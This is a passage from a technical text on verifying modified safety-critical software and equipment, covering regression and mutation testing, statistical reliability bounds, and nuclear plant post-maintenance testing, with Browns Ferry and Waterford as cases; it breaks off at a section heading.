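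Whether the tests are adequate is therefore a separate question. Rothermel and Harrold cite a 1996 survey of 118 software organisations in which only 12% had any way to ensure that their regression testing was adequate.

Engineers often start with coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests run, though a test can run a line without checking much about it. After a modification, they need to look at the coverage of the new and changed code in particular, because an average over the whole program can hide a gap there. Aviation companies commonly have to measure coverage anyway, as Jones points out, so they may already have much of the data they need to select tests.

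Suppose the plant lowers its limit from 12 bar to 10. The programmer edits line 6 of the original ten-line program but types 11 by mistake. A safe method selects tests B, C and D. The program doesn't trip at 5 bar and does trip at 12 and 15, which is all correct under the new limit. Test A would also pass. Together the four tests run every line and take both sides of every branch, but the vessel can still stay at 10.5 bar without a trip. The old suite contains no modification-revealing test for this edit, so a method that selected no tests would not have missed one.

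Mutation testing can expose this kind of weakness. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. If all the tests pass on a faulty copy, they cannot detect that fault. Here the tool might change the 11 on line 6 to 12, and all four tests would still pass. If it changed the 11 to 13, test C would fail. The tests show only that the limit lies somewhere above 5 bar and no higher than 12. An engineer can then add tests at 9.9 and 10 bar, and the test at 10 bar fails. The tool cannot determine that the limit should be 10, so the engineer has to take that from the specification.

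Engineers can score a test suite by the share of faulty copies it detects, but they can inflate that score by choosing tests to catch those particular faults. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) uses this kind of score to compare sets of three tests. It uses one group of faulty programs to choose the sets and another to measure them, a sensible precaution for anyone who relies on such a score.

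Coverage and mutation testing both start from the code that exists. If the new specification also requires a warning at 9 bar and the programmer forgets to write it, there is no line to cover or alter. Only a test written from the new requirement will find the omission. Rothermel and Harrold describe retesting as a process in which engineers select and run old tests, write and run new ones where necessary, and then update the suite and its records. The tests at 9.9 and 10 bar would then be in the suite the next time someone edits line 6, and a safe method would select them.

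## How much failure-free testing is enough

Each test in a regression suite checks for a particular kind of fault, such as a mistyped limit. Passing them all doesn't show how often a modified system will fail in use. To support a claim like "the shutdown system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand", engineers need tests that resemble real demands, drawn at random in the proportions in which those demands occur. They count how many the system handles without a failure.

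### From a run of passes to a failure rate

If a system has an unknown probability *p* of failing on any one demand, it handles *n* independent demands in a row correctly with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.001, it would still get through 1,000 demands 37% of the time, so 1,000 passes are weak evidence that *p* is any lower than that. It would get through 2,995 demands just under 5% of the time, and a worse system would do so even less often. Engineers who require 2,995 passes can therefore claim 95% confidence that *p* is below 0.001, meaning that a system with a *p* of 0.001 or higher would have less than a 5% chance of passing.

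In general, to claim with confidence *C* that the chance of failure per demand is below *p*, after a test with no failures, engineers need (1 − *p*)ⁿ to be no more than 1 − *C*. Taking natural logarithms gives the number of tests, rounded up:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For 95% confidence and *p* = 0.001, this is −2.9957 / −0.0010005, or 2,995 tests.

| Claimed limit on the chance of failure | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
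| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

For small *p*, 95% confidence takes about 3/*p* failure-free tests, so a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many. If each simulated demand takes a minute, testing takes about 50 hours for the 0.001 claim and about three weeks for the 0.0001 claim. Closing the real valve 2,995 times is impractical, so these tests can only cover the logic unit, and the valve needs separate evidence.

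The formula compares one version with a fixed limit. Comparing two versions of a language model on the same prompts takes different statistics.

### What the tests have to be like

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a nuclear reactor where this formula's conditions seemed reasonable. Separately from licensing, the utility offered its regulator a statistical test of the software that shuts the reactor down. The design allowed a failure probability of 0.001 per demand, and the plan was to run 5,000 simulated demands without a failure. To generate each demand, the testers picked a type of accident, such as a pipe break, according to how often each type was expected, then drew details such as the break's size and location at random. The utility and the regulator both accepted that the simulated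 demands were realistic and that the testers could correctly judge whether the software had handled each one.

Unrealistic inputs can make the result worthless. With the filter constant of 0.05, the pressure vessel's trip logic can miss a high pressure just after a restart. Suppose one real demand in a hundred comes at such a moment and the logic misses all of those. Its chance of failing on a real demand is then at least 0.01, but it can pass a million tests if every simulated demand begins with the system already running. The same problem rules out counting passes in an ordinary regression suite, because engineers chose those tests to probe particular cases.

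Errors in judging the results weaken the claim more predictably. If the checking program detects only half of all failures, 2,995 apparent passes support a limit of 0.002 instead of 0.001.

Independence matters because running the same simulated pipe break 2,995 times gives little more evidence than running it once. Littlewood and Wright thought independence was a reasonable assumption for the reactor, where real demands come far apart and the system restarts after each one. The assumption is much harder to defend for a car's software, which makes many decisions a minute in much the same traffic and weather. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, worked out the most pessimistic conclusion for an assessor who doubts that such decisions are independent. As failure-free decisions accumulate, this assessor's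 confidence rises at first, then falls and eventually approaches zero, because a very long run without failure may just mean that the car has only been in easy conditions.

### After a failure and a fix

If the reactor software fails on the 1,000th simulated demand, the regulator will require the utility to remove the fault, regardless of the statistics. The repaired software then needs a new test, and someone has to decide how long that test should be.

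One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test. This seems strict because it gives no credit for the 999 successes, but Littlewood and Wright point out that it also ignores the failure. If a utility could restart the test after each failure, its software would eventually pass even if nobody repaired it. Software that fails on exactly one demand in a thousand has a 1% chance of passing each attempt, so it would more likely than not pass within 69 attempts.

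Littlewood and Wright propose counting all the demands and failures since testing began. Their Bayesian method starts from a prior distribution (how likely each possible failure chance is before testing) and updates it with the results. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, the software needs 4,602 failure-free demands for 99% confidence that it meets the 0.001 limit, one fewer than the formula gives. With one failure it needs 6,635 demands in total, and with two it needs 8,402. If the software fails on the 1,000th demand, it therefore needs 5,635 more failure-free demands after the repair.

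Under this rule, though, a failure on the last demand of the first test leaves only 2,033 more demands to run, so the second test is shorter than the first. Littlewood and Wright prefer to state the requirement as a prediction. After *n* failure-free demands, and from the same starting point, the chance of no failure in the next *m* demands is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The original 4,602 failure-free demands give a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46. Making the same prediction after one failure requires 9,229 demands in total.

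| First failure occurs on demand | Further demands if the original test is repeated | Under the 0.001 limit | Under the 46-demand prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4,602 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 4,602 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 4,602 | 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

After the repair, the 999 earlier successes should not count as a failure-free record, because nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the chance of failure. Faults differ by several orders of magnitude in how often they cause failures, and this one may have been among those that cause them least often. The failure is also evidence about how well the developers wrote the rest of the program.

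The repair may even have made the software worse. Littlewood and Wright say their model leaves this out, because it assumes the same chance of failure before and after the repair. This is a serious gap for the 2,033-demand test, which relies heavily on successes from before the repair. It matters less under the prediction rule, since the repaired version must always pass a longer test than the original.

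Sometimes no amount of further testing makes up for a failure. Salako and Muhammad consider software that decides whether a car's safety monitor should intervene. The software can make two kinds of error, intervening needlessly or not intervening when it should. If the assessor's earlier evidence leaves open that one of these errors is impossible, and that error then happens once, no finite number of further successes restores 95% confidence under the most pessimistic reading of that evidence. If the assessor can show that both errors always had some tiny probability, confidence can be restored, but in one of their examples this takes about ten trillion further decisions.

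### How much of the old version's record carries over

Many modifications are not made in response to a failed test. For example, a plant may replace one routine in a shutdown system that has run without trouble for years. Under IEC 61508, past operation counts as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think this is too strict, because a small change can greatly reduce reliability but rarely does. The old record is therefore still relevant, but it is hard to work out how much less weight it should carry after the change.

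Simulated test results can sometimes carry over completely to a changed version. Suppose the engineers kept the 2,995 random demands they ran on the baseline and recorded which code each one used. If the conditions for safe test selection hold, they only have to rerun the demands that used code the change affected. If those pass, the new version has in effect passed all 2,995. This works only if the programmer didn't use those demands to make the change, because then they would no longer be a random sample for the new version.

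Real operation is harder to carry over, because engineers usually can't replay it. Suppose the old version handled 10,000 real demands without a failure, which suggests a failure chance near 0.0001. The engineers are 90% confident that the change did no harm, but they know nothing about how bad the new version is if it did. The cautious assumption is that a harmed version fails every time:

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1

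The new version may therefore fail on one demand in ten, a thousand times as often as the old record suggests. Extending that record to a million failure-free demands would still leave the bound at 0.1, because nearly all of it comes from the doubt about the change. If the engineers could reduce that doubt from 10% to 1%, the bound would fall to about 0.01.

They can also limit how bad a harmed version could be. Strigini (2025), in slides for a dependable computing workshop, recommends such "backup" arguments, which still hold if the main claim is wrong. If an analysis of the trip logic shows that even a harmed version would miss at most one demand in a hundred, the bound is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.001.

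### What a claim of "no worse than before" is worth

Testing the new version reduces the bound quickly at first. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues calculated this using conservative Bayesian inference in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020). Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution, which few people can justify. With the conservative method, the assessor makes only a few statements that the evidence supports, then calculates the worst result consistent with them.

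In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old version's chance of failure is at most 0.001 and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. The middle column below shows the worst-case chance that the new version fails on its next demand. For the last column, the assessor also gives the old version a 50% chance of having no faults.

| Failure-free tests of the new version | Without the fault-free claim | With the fault-free claim |
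| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00036 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.00004 |

The first ten tests help so much because a version that fails every time cannot pass any of them. The worst remaining possibility is a version that fails on about one demand in ten, which would still pass all ten tests 37% of the time. In the middle column, the bound never falls below 0.001, however many tests the new version passes, because the assessor has only said that the old version is probably no worse than 0.001 and that the new one is probably no worse than the old. Both could be exactly 0.001. With the fault-free claim, the bound can fall below that value.

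Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old version's distribution as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even if the assessor is completely certain that the new version is no worse. If the old version was poor, the new one may have improved just enough to pass many tests while still failing fairly often, and this prior doesn't account for that possibility. With one of their distributions, which has an average failure chance of 0.001, this prior gives 0.000009 after 100,000 failure-free tests, while the cautious answer is 0.000026, almost three times as high.

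The reason for believing that the new version is no worse also matters. If engineers add an independent monitor that can also trip the valve, the new system should miss a demand only if the old one would have missed it too, however good or bad the old system was. For this kind of change, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, found that a longer record for the old system can raise confidence in the new one but never lower it. Before any new tests, though, that confidence never exceeds the confidence in the change itself. With 90% confidence in the change, a practically endless record for the old system and a design goal of 0.0001, their formula gives 95% confidence in the 0.001 limit after about 830 new failure-free tests, instead of 2,995.

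Things are different if the engineers replace the whole trip logic with a program written by better methods. They may know that the new kind of program is better than the old kind nine times out of ten, but a very long failure-free record suggests that their old program was unusually good, which makes the new one less likely to be better. In one example from Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues, confidence in the new version rises until the old one has handled about 500 million demands without failure, and then falls.

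In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) examine how much a self-driving car's safe operation in a city in winter shows about its safety in summer, when dangerous situations are rarer. They find that, given 90% confidence that the car is no less safe in summer, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

That figure is best read as a rough guide. The paper gives a cautious confidence of 0.844 after 200 summer scenarios and no winter ones. But its assumptions allow an 80% chance that the failure rate is 0.0001 and a 20% chance that it is just over 0.001, and in that case Bayes' rule gives only 0.827:

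0.8 × 0.9999²⁰⁰ / (0.8 × 0.9999²⁰⁰ + 0.2 × 0.999²⁰⁰) ≈ 0.827

The paper also leaves software updates to future work.

All of these results depend on the confidence that a change did no harm, and there is rarely good evidence for putting a number on it. In 2020, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had done so. The number could come from the share of similar past changes that made a system less reliable, but few organisations seem to have that record. Dubin and colleagues' recall figures don't give this share, because a modification can make a device less reliable without causing a recall. Without that record, the most useful thing engineers can do is try several values. If the claim holds at 99% confidence in the change but fails at 90%, they need more tests of the new version.

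### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems have to be so reliable that these methods hardly help. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that their earlier work was prompted by a requirement for some safety-critical systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the zero-failure formula, 95% confidence that a system meets this requirement takes about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take 340 years.

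In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini argued that no available method could demonstrate such low failure rates for complex software. They examined testing, models that predict how reliability grows as programmers remove faults, models of a system's structure, and arguments from good engineering practice. They concluded that combining these methods helps, but not enough to solve the problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level, but also acknowledges that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

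Testing can't establish that software has no faults, but analysis and a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification can make this plausible. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that an aircraft's software is fault-free, and the aircraft then completes 1,000 test flights without a failure. Even under the worst assumption about how often the software would fail if it had faults, the chance of no failure in the next 1,000 flights is about 97%. It is 93% for the next 10,000 and never falls below 90%, however many flights follow. An assessor who instead starts by treating every probability of failure per flight as equally likely gets only 50% for the next 1,000 flights after the same tests.

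*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses this reasoning to explain how airliners can enter service after perhaps a thousand test flights, although a successful type may make a hundred million flights or more. At first, the evidence only has to cover the first six months and a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six months and a larger fleet. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini apply a similar approach to self-driving cars in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, and the same kind of arithmetic can help set sample sizes in a staged release. The argument is weakest at the start, when passengers depend mostly on the 90% and hardly at all on experience. A modification takes the system back towards that point, because both the proof and the flights were for the old program.

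Another reply is to use two systems of different designs, so that neither has to be extremely reliable. The reactor software could have a limit as modest as 0.001 because the plant had other protection, notably a simple secondary system without software. If two systems each failed on one demand in 1,000, and their failures were independent, both would fail on one demand in a million. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, call the assumption of independence unrealistic. Suppose 1% of demands are difficult, each system independently fails on a tenth of those, and neither fails on any other demand. Each system then has a failure chance of 0.001, but both fail together on one demand in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent across all demands.

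Combining the two replies avoids this problem. Suppose 2,995 tests support a limit of 0.001 for one system, and the assessor is 99% confident that the other, simpler one is fault-free. In the worst case, a faulty second system fails whenever the first one does. The chance of both failing is then at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, without assuming that the two fail independently. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, examines how experience with similar earlier systems could support the claim that a system is fault-free. The result still depends on the assessor's 99% confidence, and a proof can't reveal a mistake in the specification.

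Together these methods can support much stronger claims than testing alone, but none of these examples comes close to a failure rate of one in a billion hours. Zhao, Salako and colleagues wrote in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that it was an open question how to combine the different kinds of evidence in a statistically principled way.

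## Testing before return to service, and postponing what cannot yet be tested

Nobody can run 2,995 tests on a real pump or valve after every repair. Technicians in a nuclear plant typically run the repaired equipment once or a few times before the operators rely on it again. So few tests give almost no evidence about the failure rate, because a valve that sticks on one demand in three would still pass a single test two times out of three. A test can reveal a gross mistake, such as a wire on the wrong terminal, but only if it exercises the function the mistake disabled.

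### Who chooses the test and what it has to cover

Contractors operate most of the nuclear facilities owned by the US Department of Energy (DOE). *Configuration Management* (2016), DOE's current standard for controlling changes to these facilities, requires the contractor to specify the tests and their acceptance criteria (the results that count as a pass) in the same package of documents as the proposed change. People who did not produce the design must then verify that the tests and criteria are appropriate. DOE also recommends that the engineer assigned to each safety system approve the test procedure and, later, the results. Setting the criteria beforehand helps because an engineer who already knows that a valve took eleven seconds to close, and that everyone is waiting to restart, may be tempted to justify that result.

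Routine maintenance usually involves less paperwork. Under Nuclear Northeast's *Operations Testing* (2006), a procedure for the Indian Point plant in New York, the person who prepares the test first judges whether the work needs a formal test, and the shift manager makes the final decision. Some jobs don't need one, and operators return the equipment to service in the usual way. A formal test is normally necessary if the plant must show that the equipment is operable (able to perform its safety function), or if a fault could injure someone, damage equipment or reduce the plant's output.

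The scope of the test depends on the work done, but it often has to extend beyond the part the technicians meant to touch. In one of the procedure's examples, a technician disconnects a single wire from a safety-related device. A hand or tool may have loosened another wire, so the engineers consider testing the whole device, based on how likely a fault is and how much it would matter. But if technicians worked on only one of several pumps, they only need to run the part of the surveillance test (the periodic test that the plant's licence requires) that covers that pump. A test on a workbench is generally not enough, because carrying and installing the device can damage it.

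The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States, has inspectors check a sample of these tests. Its current inspection instructions, *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026), took effect in July 2026. At most sites, inspectors examine at least 30 to 35 surveillance and post-maintenance tests a year. They verify that each post-maintenance test covers the safety functions that the work "could have affected", not just those the technicians intended to change. For the new valve controller on the pressure vessel, this would include what happens when the signal wire breaks, even if the work was ordered as a like-for-like replacement.

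The acceptance criteria come from documents that existed before the repair, such as the plant's design documents, its licence or an industry standard. Test conditions matter as much as the criteria. For example, NRC inspectors consider whether technicians tested a part of the residual heat removal system, which cools the reactor after shutdown, at the highest reasonable pressure. The system works over a wide range of pressures, and a part that holds at low pressure may leak at high pressure. Under Indian Point's procedure, technicians run both pumps at once when they check a switch that responds to low inlet pressure, because one pump alone would not lower the pressure as far.

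Before the changed system returns to service, DOE also requires the contractor to train staff on the modification and its effects in normal, abnormal and emergency operation. No equipment test can meet this requirement. After Boeing made MCAS more powerful, for example, pilots would not have learned from even a perfect software test that they had to react within seconds.

### What a passed test can miss

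Some mistakes let equipment work on the day of the test and fail months later. NRC inspectors look for these separately. A technician may not have tightened a bolt enough, may have left debris in a pipe, or may have forgotten to switch back on the heating that keeps a pipe from freezing. The only reliable way to catch some of these mistakes is to look while the equipment is still open. Plants therefore use hold points, where work stops until someone has verified a feature that will be hidden afterwards.

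A valid pass can also become unreliable later. Another team may work on the same system after the test and disable something that worked during it, so inspectors check what work has been completed since. If a measuring instrument fails a calibration check, the plant should review every test that used it to see whether the results still hold, because a pressure gauge that reads 5% too high, for example, could make a failed test look like a pass.

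Equipment that fails the test normally stays out of service. Under DOE (1993), a since-replaced edition of DOE's standard, the contractor could either complete a technical review and any resulting work, or restore the equipment to its original condition and test it. Restored equipment needs a test because removing a modification also changes the equipment.

Under the first route, the review may find the equipment acceptable even though it missed a criterion. This can be legitimate if the limit is much stricter than the safety analysis requires, but it can also be a way of explaining away a failure. When a plant justifies a failed surveillance test like this, NRC inspectors assess whether the engineering evaluation is an acceptable basis for calling the equipment operable. A failure can also mean that the engineers overlooked something in the change impact analysis. If so, they should look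 for other effects they may have missed, as well as repairing the part that failed.

### The rule for postponing a test

Some tests need conditions that exist only while the plant is running. At Indian Point, for instance, functional tests may not verify how much heat a cooler can remove, so the procedure has staff monitor it later, when the plant produces enough heat. A reactor generally may not start up until certain safety equipment is operable, but if that equipment needs such a test, staff cannot show that it is operable until the reactor has started up.

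The technical specifications, the part of a US reactor's licence that lists which equipment must be operable and when, include a rule for this. Its standard wording appears in *Limiting Condition for Operation (LCO) Applicability*, which belongs to the explanatory notes, or "Bases", for the US version of the EPR reactor. If the plant's present condition makes a post-maintenance test impossible, the operators may consider the equipment operable provided that

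- technicians have tested it "to the extent possible" and it has passed, and
- nobody has any other reason to think that it would fail to do its job.

The plant may then move to a condition in which technicians can complete the remaining tests.

The Bases illustrate the rule with a main steam safety valve, which opens when the steam pressure gets too high. After technicians work on the valve while the reactor is shut down, it needs a functional test at a specified pressure, which the plant can't reach until it starts up.

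1. During the shutdown, the technicians complete the other appropriate tests. They might check that they assembled the valve correctly and that its moving parts move freely.
2. If the valve passes and nobody has another reason to think it is broken, the operators treat it as operable and begin the startup.
3. When the steam reaches the specified pressure, the technicians carry out the remaining test.
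4. If the valve fails, it is no longer operable, and the operators have to take the measures that the specifications prescribe for a broken valve, within the time they allow.

The second condition offers little protection against a latent fault, because nobody yet believes that the valve is broken. It mainly prevents operators from using the rule for equipment they already suspect. Most of the protection comes from the first condition, which requires testing "to the extent possible". This phrase refers to limits set by the state of the plant, such as its pressure. A test that is merely expensive or inconvenient is still possible, so the technicians have to do it before startup.

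The rule doesn't set a limit in days. This matters little for the steam valve, because the plant reaches the pressure needed for the test on its way to full power. But if a cooler can only be tested properly in the hottest week of summer and is repaired in October, the same wording would allow a delay of nine months. The specifications are more definite elsewhere. A plant that discovers it has missed a surveillance test has 24 hours or one normal test interval, whichever is longer, to carry it out. Technicians who have to put equipment back into service just to test it may do so only for the time "absolutely necessary".

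DOE's standard is looser. It recommends finishing all tests before handing the system to its operators "unless specific tests are to be done post-turnover", but its section on post-turnover tests gives no criteria for choosing them. Anyone who relies on such a clause needs another way to judge how long a test can be delayed.

### How much risk a delay adds

A postponed test does harm only if the work left a fault and a demand occurs before the test reveals it. Let *q* be the chance that there is such a fault. Demands occur at random, on average *r* times a year, and the test takes place *T* years after the return to service. The chance of at least one demand in that time is 1 − e^(−*rT*). If the fault is present from the start, makes the function fail on every demand, and has no influence on how often demands occur, then

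chance of a failed demand before the test = *q* × (1 − e^(−*rT*)) ≈ *q* × *r* × *T*

The approximation on the right is good when *rT* is small.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the new controller on the pressure vessel has a hidden fault, and the pressure rises too high about once in ten years. If the plant waits 30 days to test the valve, the risk is 0.02 × 0.1 × 30/365, or about 0.00016. If it waits a year, the risk is about 0.002. Over 20 years the approximation would give 0.04, which is impossible because the chance of a fault is 0.02. The full formula gives 0.017. If the plant never tests the valve, the risk approaches *q*, which is 0.02 here.

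The technicians can also reduce *q* before the restart. If the tests they can already run would find nine out of ten such faults, and the controller passes them, the chance that a fault remains falls from 2% to about 0.2%.

| Delay before the final test | Chance of a failed demand, with no earlier test | After passing tests that find nine faults in ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 1.8 million |
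| 30 days | 1 in 6,100 | 1 in 60,000 |
| 1 year | 1 in 530 | 1 in 5,200 |
| 20 years | 1 in 58 | 1 in 570 |

Passing the partial tests reduces the risk about as much as shortening the delay from 30 days to three. This is a good reason for the rule to require testing as far as possible, even when the decisive test has to wait.

Waiting is sometimes safer. Suppose the plant could test the valve today only by interrupting production, and the interruption had a 1% chance of causing a dangerous rise in pressure before the test was complete. The interruption alone would add a risk of 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.0002, which is slightly more than the risk of waiting 30 days for a planned shutdown.

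The inputs are often uncertain. A plant could estimate *q* from how often its post-maintenance tests have failed, but it would have to leave out faults that its earlier checks usually catch. The demand rate may also be higher than average just after a restart, when operators are changing many settings and other repaired equipment is unproven. If demands come ten times as often in the first three days, those days are as risky as 30 ordinary ones. The risks of separate postponements also add up. Under the assumptions above, forty tests that each wait 30 days give a combined risk of about 0.0065, more than three times that of one test that waits a year.

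The formula underestimates the risk if the same mistake can both cause a demand and disable the protection against it. A wrongly scaled pressure reading could do both if the plant used it to control the feed as well as to trip the valve. The formula also assumes that the final test would reveal the fault. If it wouldn't, the plant remains exposed after the test, while the operators believe the exposure has ended.

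### Browns Ferry

Any fault that a postponed test would catch stays hidden only until the test is run, but if the test is omitted, the fault may stay hidden until a real event exposes it. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, proposed omitting two tests at its Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. In 2004 it had asked the NRC to let units 2 and 3, which were already running at 105% of their original power, run at 120%.

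When the reactors were new, TVA ran two kinds of large transient test, in which operators deliberately disturb the whole plant at high power. In one, they closed all eight main steam isolation valves at once, which stopped steam from leaving the reactor through the main steam lines. In the other, they suddenly shut the valves that admit steam to the turbine, as happens when the turbine trips or the generator loses its connection to the grid. Both tests make the pressure in the reactor rise quickly, so the reactor has to shut itself down and relief valves have to open. The guidelines for large power increases discussed the need to repeat these tests, and TVA's *Response to NRC's Request for Additional Information* (2005) explained why the company did not intend to.

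Its first argument was that other tests covered the individual parts. Technicians tested the relief valves at every refuelling outage, would measure the closing time of the modified isolation valves, and could check the turbine controls with simulated signals. The normal reactor pressure would stay the same, so the relief valves needed no new settings.

TVA also cited seven unplanned shutdowns from full power at units 2 and 3 since 1999, in which the systems had responded as expected each time. None of the seven involved a closure of the isolation valves, but one had occurred at another plant, Hatch 2, in 2001 at 113% of its original power, and the response there was also as expected.

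TVA also argued that the valve test would be much milder than the event in the safety analysis. The analysis assumed that the reactor failed to shut down on the first signal, that one relief valve was out of service, and that the pressure was already high at the start. Together with a less favourable closing pattern for the valves, these assumptions added roughly 140 psi (10 bar) to the predicted peak pressure. TVA therefore expected to learn too little from the test to justify an otherwise unnecessary shutdown from high power. It presented the comparison as a qualitative judgement, without a calculation.

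The first argument is the weakest, because a large transient test is supposed to show how the parts work together. TVA itself said that three of its changes, to the feedwater and condensate pumps, the isolation valves and the turbine controls, affected equipment that is needed in such an event and interacts with other systems. The operating experience is better evidence on this point, but at Browns Ferry it came from 105% power, not 120%. TVA also cited the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland, which had deliberately tripped its turbine at two higher power levels after its own power increase. The results largely matched the predictions, but during the tests engineers found they had to fine-tune the opening of the turbine bypass valves.

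The comparison with the safety analysis is convincing for peak pressure. If a model predicts that the reactor will survive a severe event, a test showing that it survives a mild one adds little evidence. But a test can also reveal mistakes that no model includes, such as an incorrectly set or wired control.

The formula for the risk of waiting helps to explain why the two tests deserve separate decisions. Six of the seven shutdowns involved a turbine or generator trip, and the two reactors had run at 105% for about twelve reactor-years in total, so each reactor had about one trip every two years. If TVA omitted the turbine test, an unplanned trip would therefore probably test much the same things within a few years. The test is also a demand itself, so it is certain to cause the failure if there is a fault. Its advantage is that the operators can choose when to run it, prepare for it and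 begin at lower power. That helps, but perhaps less than it seems when a trip will soon happen anyway. A closure of all the isolation valves at high power is much rarer, so a fault that only this event reveals could stay hidden for many years.

TVA made a parallel argument for unit 1 in another *Response to NRC's Request for Additional Information*, but the NRC decided differently. In September 2006 it told TVA that it planned to make both tests a licence condition, to be completed within 30 days of the unit reaching 105% power. Unit 1 had been idle since March 1985, as NRC (2007) noted when it approved the 5% increase. The unit therefore had no recent operating record of its own, which may be why experience from units 2 and 3 was not enough.

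The condition postponed the tests without waiving them. At the rate of trips seen at the other two units, the chance of an unplanned trip before the 30 days were over was about 4%, and probably higher for a reactor that had just restarted after 22 years.

TVA carried out the valve test on 23 June 2007. Two days later it submitted *Exigent Technical Specifications (TS) Change TS-461* (2007), an urgent request to change the condition. A disturbance at the plant on 9 June had already provided some evidence about a load rejection, and the NRC asked how this event, together with modelling, gave confidence that the unit would meet the criteria at 105% power. TVA answered in its *Response to Request for Additional Information (RAI)*. In August the NRC removed the condition with its *Issuance of Amendment Regarding Deletion of License Condition 2.G.(2)* (2007). It approved the larger power increase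 for all three units only in August 2017, on an application from 2015, according to its *Browns Ferry, Units 1, 2, and 3 Approved Power Uprate Application Information*.

### The Waterford diesel generator

At the Waterford 3 plant in Louisiana, the fault developed gradually after the equipment had returned to service. In January 2024, technicians replaced the governor, which regulates the engine's fuel, on emergency diesel generator A, one of the generators that supply the plant's safety equipment if the grid fails. Afterwards a lever in the linkage between the governor and the engine was a quarter of an inch out of position, but the generator started and stopped normally for months. On 9 October it was due to run for 24 hours, but it tripped after 2.79 hours because a screw had worked its way out and the linkage had come apart.

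The NRC found that the plant's work orders, some from 2016, lacked adequate instructions for the maintenance and the inspection afterwards. The orders had no suitable criteria for checking that technicians had installed every part, that neighbouring connections were tight and that nothing in the linkage was binding. In June 2025 the NRC rated the finding White, which means low to moderate safety significance. Entergy, the plant's operator, accepted in its *Reply to a Notice of Violation* (2025) that its instructions had been deficient but disputed the rating.

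The disagreement was about *T*, the length of time during which the generator could not be relied on. Entergy put it at 3.53 days. According to its analysis, each time the engine stopped, the lever swept across rapidly and its corner struck the joint, reducing the tension that held the screw in place. The stop on 7 October removed the last of that tension, and vibration during the run two days later turned the screw until it came out. Entergy argued that the generator would have kept running in a real emergency before 7 October, because the screw lost tension only when the engine stopped.

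The NRC considered this plausible but not necessarily the most likely explanation. It was not convinced that the generator could have run for the required 24 hours in an emergency before that date. It therefore gave the generator credit for its first 24 hours of running after the January work and counted everything from then until the repair as exposure. It also noted that its rules would have supported using half the time from January to October, since nobody could establish when the generator had become unreliable. Half that period is more than four months, at least 35 times Entergy's 3.53 days. For a given rate of demands, the estimated risk grows by about the same factor.

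Entergy's laboratory tests give some support to its account, but not enough to settle the date. In two of twelve trials with a screw that had already lost its tension, vibration removed the screw completely, after about 10 and 42 minutes. In several others, the screw was between half and three quarters of the way out when the engineers stopped the test.

The company also makes two claims about these tests that are hard to reconcile. It concludes that vibration does not loosen a screw that still has some tension, which assumes that its test rig shook the joint at least as severely as the engine does. But it explains why most of the screws did not come out completely by saying that the real engine, which vibrates in many directions, would loosen them faster than the rig did. If so, the engine might also loosen a screw that still has some tension, and the generator could have become unreliable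 well before 7 October.

A longer run right after the January work would probably not have prevented the failure, because the screw was still tight enough then. Inspecting the linkage might have prevented it. The NRC's inspection procedure lists tightening among the practices that may cause latent problems that a post-maintenance test may not reveal. The case also doesn't fit the risk formula, which assumes that the fault is present from the start. Here the chance of a failure grew with use, so an early pass gave less assurance with every month. If Entergy's explanation is right, the shutdowns at the end of the monthly test runs were loosening the screw, although a planned run also exposed the fault, rather than a loss of the grid.

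## When periodic tests and real events can count as verification

The 24-hour run that exposed the loose linkage at Waterford came nine months after the work on the governor. Plants run such tests on a fixed schedule, whether or not the equipment has changed, and occasionally a real emergency also puts the equipment to use. Engineers who have just modified equipment often want to count one of these tests or emergencies towards verifying the change. Doing so saves a test and sometimes gives better evidence than a dedicated test would. But a check made for another purpose may miss what the modification could have broken.

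### Three kinds of credit in nuclear plants

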